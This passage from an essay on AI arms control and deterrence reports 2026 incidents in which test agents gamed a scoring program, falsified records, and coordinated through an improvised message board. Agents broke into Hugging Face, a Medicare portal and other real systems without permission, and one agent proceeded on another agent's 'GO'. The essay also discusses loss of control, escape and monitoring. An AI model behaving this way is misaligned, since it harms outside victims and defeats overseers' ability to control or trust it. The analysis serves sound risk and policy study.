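Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that AI arms control is so hard because civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so an inspector who could verify limits on one would also see economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example with special hardware or watermarks. A security processor might also reduce the problem if it could prove that a chip had stayed within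 a limit without revealing anything else.

Both proposals would take years of cooperation to implement. A government that already fears its rival's project is unlikely to wait that long, so these measures have to be in place before the fear becomes acute.

### What governments have done

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and a founder of MIRI, proposed in *TIME* in 2023 that states which agreed to halt advanced AI development should be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement. When Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM two years later, they named no government that had threatened force over a rival's AI programme. They accepted that building superintelligence was not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but expected this to change as officials understood the danger.

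American officials have talked openly about a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race. But in 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no real race to AGI had begun. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models for anyone to use.

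So far, there is little public evidence of the behaviour the theory predicts. Governments may not believe that a lead would be decisive, or may not think anyone is close to one. Covert sabotage could also have happened without becoming public.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to hold continuing talks about which developments would lead to sabotage. Such talks could help with the problem Arnold describes, since a government that saw something alarming in a rival's data centre could ask about it before acting. They would help less with the commitment problem, because if the rival confirmed that it was close to superintelligence, its promise to use it peacefully would be no easier to believe.

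## Harm from AI systems that no government ordered

A nuclear weapon can explode by accident, but it can't choose a target as an AI agent can. An agent is a program built around an AI model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running code and using websites, with little human approval. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and no government was involved.

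A threat of retaliation is meant to influence a decision to attack, and in this case nobody had decided to attack. If AI agents could do much greater damage in the same way, neither calm politics nor a strong deterrent would be enough to prevent it.

### How people could lose control of AI

In September 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several ways this could happen. A system might pursue a flawed measure of success to an extreme ("proxy gaming"). Its goals might drift as it adapts to new circumstances. It might seek power because power is useful for many goals, or appear to be under control when it isn't. The paper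 treats these dangers as separate from deliberate misuse, competitive pressure and organisational accidents, though several could contribute to the same disaster.

The argument that this could end in catastrophe has four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue goals with little supervision | Observed at several companies |
| Their goals can diverge from their instructions | Observed, usually as an improper way of completing an assigned task |
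| They can reach systems that matter | Observed for company servers and a government statistics portal, but not for weapons or military networks |
| The harm could become catastrophic | A forecast |

An agent's goals can diverge from its instructions even if it has no larger ambition. When an operator tests how well an agent can solve a problem, an agent whose training has rewarded high scores may look for a way to get the score without solving the problem, which is roughly what happened in July.

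### The attack on Hugging Face

According to a technical report by OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents for the file. It left the note in a service that OpenAI used to supply agents with software. Other agents added their own notes, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By the end of the month, some of them had also used the service to reach the internet.

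One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

In one of these tests, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI had removed many of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

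METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

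The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the text, so they began looking for ways to deceive the program or tamper with it. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, and METR thinks the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the text was obtained, so it would have accepted the answers the agents already had.

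Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. Activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and began stopping the tests that day. It later isolated the model behind most of the attack and paused some of its training.

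Some agents found the message board, judged the attack unethical and took no part. Another recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO", as though that agent had the authority to permit it.

These findings are good evidence of proxy gaming. They also show limited power-seeking, since some agents collected passwords and access that did not help with their own tasks but might be useful to the group. The evidence of deception is mixed. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents deliberately created, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool the scoring program.

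OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important was removed without a note in the text. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models did not have to escape, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access.

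In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the website's security systems removed it. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

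Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. This fits the Mythos run, in which the model had wrongly concluded that everything it saw was simulated. It fits the Opus runs less well, because a model that has identified its target as a real company should stop. A false belief can still do as much damage as a bad goal, since an agent connected to a power station by mistake could shut it down thinking it was completing an exercise.

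The best-documented intrusion into a government system was in Australia. Early on 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Nobody stopped the agent because nobody had noticed it, and it obtained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

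OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Not all of these incidents caused serious damage. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how its AI agents went rogue on US government websites* (2026) describes one disclosure, about unexpected behaviour on several American government sites. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

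In November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. This is harder to explain as cheating on a task than the behaviour OpenAI had disclosed earlier. The company suspected it was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but was not sure.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. None of the incidents described here began in a political crisis, and none was catastrophic.

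### Whether threats can deter an agent

Deterrence by threat of punishment works only if the victim can find out who attacked and the attacker cares about the punishment, and AI agents make both conditions difficult to meet.

When Hugging Face announced the July intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised the agents were its own when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that they had already been cancelled. Other victims waited much longer to find out who was responsible.

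| Victim | Date of the intrusion | When the victim could learn who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| Organisations that Claude models entered | From April | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | 10 September |

The victims in the last two rows learned of the intrusions only because the developers told them. A capable intelligence agency would watch its networks more closely than a health agency watches an old statistics portal. But tracing an attack to a company's servers would not show whether the company, its government or no one had ordered it.

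Threatening the agent itself is unlikely to help. An agent whose run will end in a few hours has no cities or armed forces to lose. In July the agents did react to the penalty they expected for cheating, but many did so by trying to hide the evidence. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others, so the prospect of being switched off would not have deterred them.

Companies and governments have more to lose than an AI agent does. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, suggest that the international community could hold countries responsible for catastrophic AI systems built by their companies, much as the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for commercial activities in space. Such a rule would not deter an agent, but it would give governments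 a reason to make their companies more careful.

The rule works only if somebody discovers the intrusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can prevent one intrusion a year by spending 2 on better isolation. If the fine for an intrusion is 10 and victims always find out, the company will spend the 2. If victims find out only 10% of the time, the expected fine is 1 and the company saves money by doing nothing. If the law instead sets a fine of 3 for an intrusion that the company reports and 50 for one that it conceals, concealment has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5. Reporting costs 3 and prevention costs 2, so prevention is the cheapest option.

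Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email. OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, which allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

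Escaped AI agents could also weaken deterrence between governments, because a state that attacks on purpose can blame one. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a covert cyberattack and lose 40 if its victim retaliated. If the victim would retaliate 40% of the time, the expected loss is 16, so the attack is not worthwhile. If the victim believes the excuse half the time and therefore retaliates only 20% of the time, the expected loss falls to 8 and the attack becomes worthwhile. The excuse is more believable now that agents have broken into real organisations, and a state could use it with or without a political crisis.

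### An intrusion that looks like a rival's attack

Suppose A and B are nuclear-armed rivals, and a company in B is testing an AI agent by having it collect figures on A's satellites. The figures are not public, so the agent breaks into the network of a contractor that also maintains software for A's missile-warning system. A's security officers see thousands of automated actions coming from B, along with stolen passwords and altered records. They have good reason to fear that B's armed forces are preparing to disable the warning system before a nuclear attack.

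A's government demands an explanation. B's government truthfully says that it ordered nothing, but it would say the same if it were guilty. B's government may not know about the test, and the company might need weeks to find the right records. OpenAI took almost two months to identify the Medicare intrusion.

In a calm year, A can probably wait safely. Its leaders have seen many intrusions by spies and none that led to an attack, so they might estimate a one in 200 chance that this one is preparation for war. They can disconnect the contractor, rely on other sensors and put more pressure on B. If the company eventually produces its records, A can compare them with what its own officers saw.

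Now suppose the same intrusion happens while B is blockading one of A's allies. A's leaders might put the chance that B is preparing to attack at 25%, and they would have less time and trust B's denials less. If they attack when that chance exceeds 20%, as in the earlier example of a large first-strike advantage, they would wait in the calm year and attack during the blockade.

Relations between governments also affect how they respond once the facts are known. Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce, a forensic investigation and a complaint from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to the head of OpenAI. It did not treat the breach as a hostile act by the United States, its ally. Australia would presumably have been more suspicious of a Chinese company's agent that took the same files.

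News of an incident may also reach leaders slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents showing that OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The delay did little harm, but a similar delay in the example could leave A's leaders to decide without an explanation that someone in their government already had.

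Officials can mistakenly blame AI for an ordinary fault. In November 2026, after disruptions at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the US aviation authority, the homeland security secretary told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. He also said he was 98% certain the disruptions were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

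The example supports the threshold view of the step from intrusion to war. It gives less support if the agent does more than steal information. An agent that disabled A's warning satellites in a calm year could create a crisis by itself, because A's leaders would have to respond with only part of their warning system working. If an agent could cause a catastrophe directly, for example by shutting down power and water across a continent, many people could die before any government decided how to respond. Good political relations would help with the recovery but would not have prevented the harm. This would be a disaster without a political crisis, though not strictly a failure of deterrence, because there would be no attacker to deter.

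### Choices made by companies

One can object that no agent acted alone, because people built the agents, gave them difficult tasks, removed their safeguards and missed the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. Competition between the companies also gave them a reason to hurry.

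OpenAI's findings support this objection. It found that repeating the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software from ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. A monitoring system that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did.

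An incident at a smaller firm shows even more clearly how much depends on the operator. In October, Trajectory Labs ran an experiment in which agents had to find official answers to mathematical problems that did not exist. The firm repeatedly told them never to give up, but did not tell them to attack anything. About 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematical test, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

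People could have prevented much of the harm in these cases, but this does not show that a political crisis was necessary. Companies compete whether or not their governments are in a confrontation, so commercial pressure is one of the peacetime causes that "technology alone" has to include. Hendrycks and colleagues list competition among the causes of AI catastrophe because it can push companies to use unsafe systems even when this is in nobody's interest.

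Better safeguards may not remove the danger either. The agents in July used flaws that nobody had known about, and a company cannot test for every combination of hidden faults, as normal accident theory predicts. Investment in safety can also increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner, according to a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz (2025) describes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

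### From small intrusions to catastrophe

A stronger objection is that breaking into a website is very different from causing a catastrophe. The agents in July ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. To do lasting, large-scale damage, agents would probably need to keep running after their developer tried to shut them down. They would also need to stay hidden, or spread faster than people could remove them.

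METR looked for this ability in February and March 2026, when four leading developers gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small operations outside their developers' control, but could not make them very resistant to a determined effort to shut them down. This is reassuring about the models of early 2026, but the assessment predates the attack on Hugging Face by several months, and newer models may be more capable.

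Specialists disagree about how soon this could change. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks significant losses of control are already happening and could spread from computer networks to financial markets. One of the investigators of the July attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

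Anthropic was more hopeful in its report on its own incidents. The company's newest model was the only one to stop after recognising a real target, and Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that better monitoring, tighter controls and further work on the models could overcome this kind of risk. It also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The company's optimism is compatible with Amodei's forecast, because a danger can be both close and preventable, but neither is evidence that a catastrophe would happen without better controls.

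As with the nuclear false alarms, a run of harmless incidents is only weak evidence of safety. If wider use of agents led to 1,000 independent incidents a year, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 63%. The record also comes from the agents of 2026, while people who fear a catastrophe are worried about more capable ones.

The incidents therefore make the argument more plausible but do not establish its conclusion. It is now harder than it was before 2026 to doubt that agents would leave their test environments, cooperate in large numbers and attack outside organisations without instructions. The remaining disagreement is about whether they could do so on a much larger scale and keep going when people tried to stop them.

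### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Contrasting an AI agent with a bomb helps explain why deterrence might fail, but it can mislead in other ways. A nuclear weapon has one main purpose, while the same AI system can help a chemist design a drug or somebody else make a poison. Klyman and Piliero think the technologies' differences matter more than their similarities. They point out that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two, whereas only a few states have ever had nuclear weapons. AI had also not yet caused mass deaths when they wrote.

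Some of these differences make agents harder to deter. A stolen warhead is missing from its owner's stockpile, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. If anyone can download a model, knowing that it carried out an attack does not reveal who was using it. When Hugging Face announced the July intrusion, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a company's restricted model or one that anyone could run.

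Other differences are reassuring. Agents depend on computers, electricity and network connections that people can cut off, and a victim can often repair the damage. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines within days, and no city could recover from a nuclear attack that quickly. A government that treated every escaped agent like a missile launch would probably overreact.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that comparing very different technologies can still be useful, because it can show which policies would not carry over. Counting and limiting warheads, for example, has no obvious equivalent for software that anyone can copy.

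Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI than try to stop it from spreading. Like Horowitz, they suggest adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their version would have governments notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. In the example of A and B, prompt notice from B could give A's leaders an innocent explanation before they settled on a hostile one. But B can report only what its companies have told it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September.
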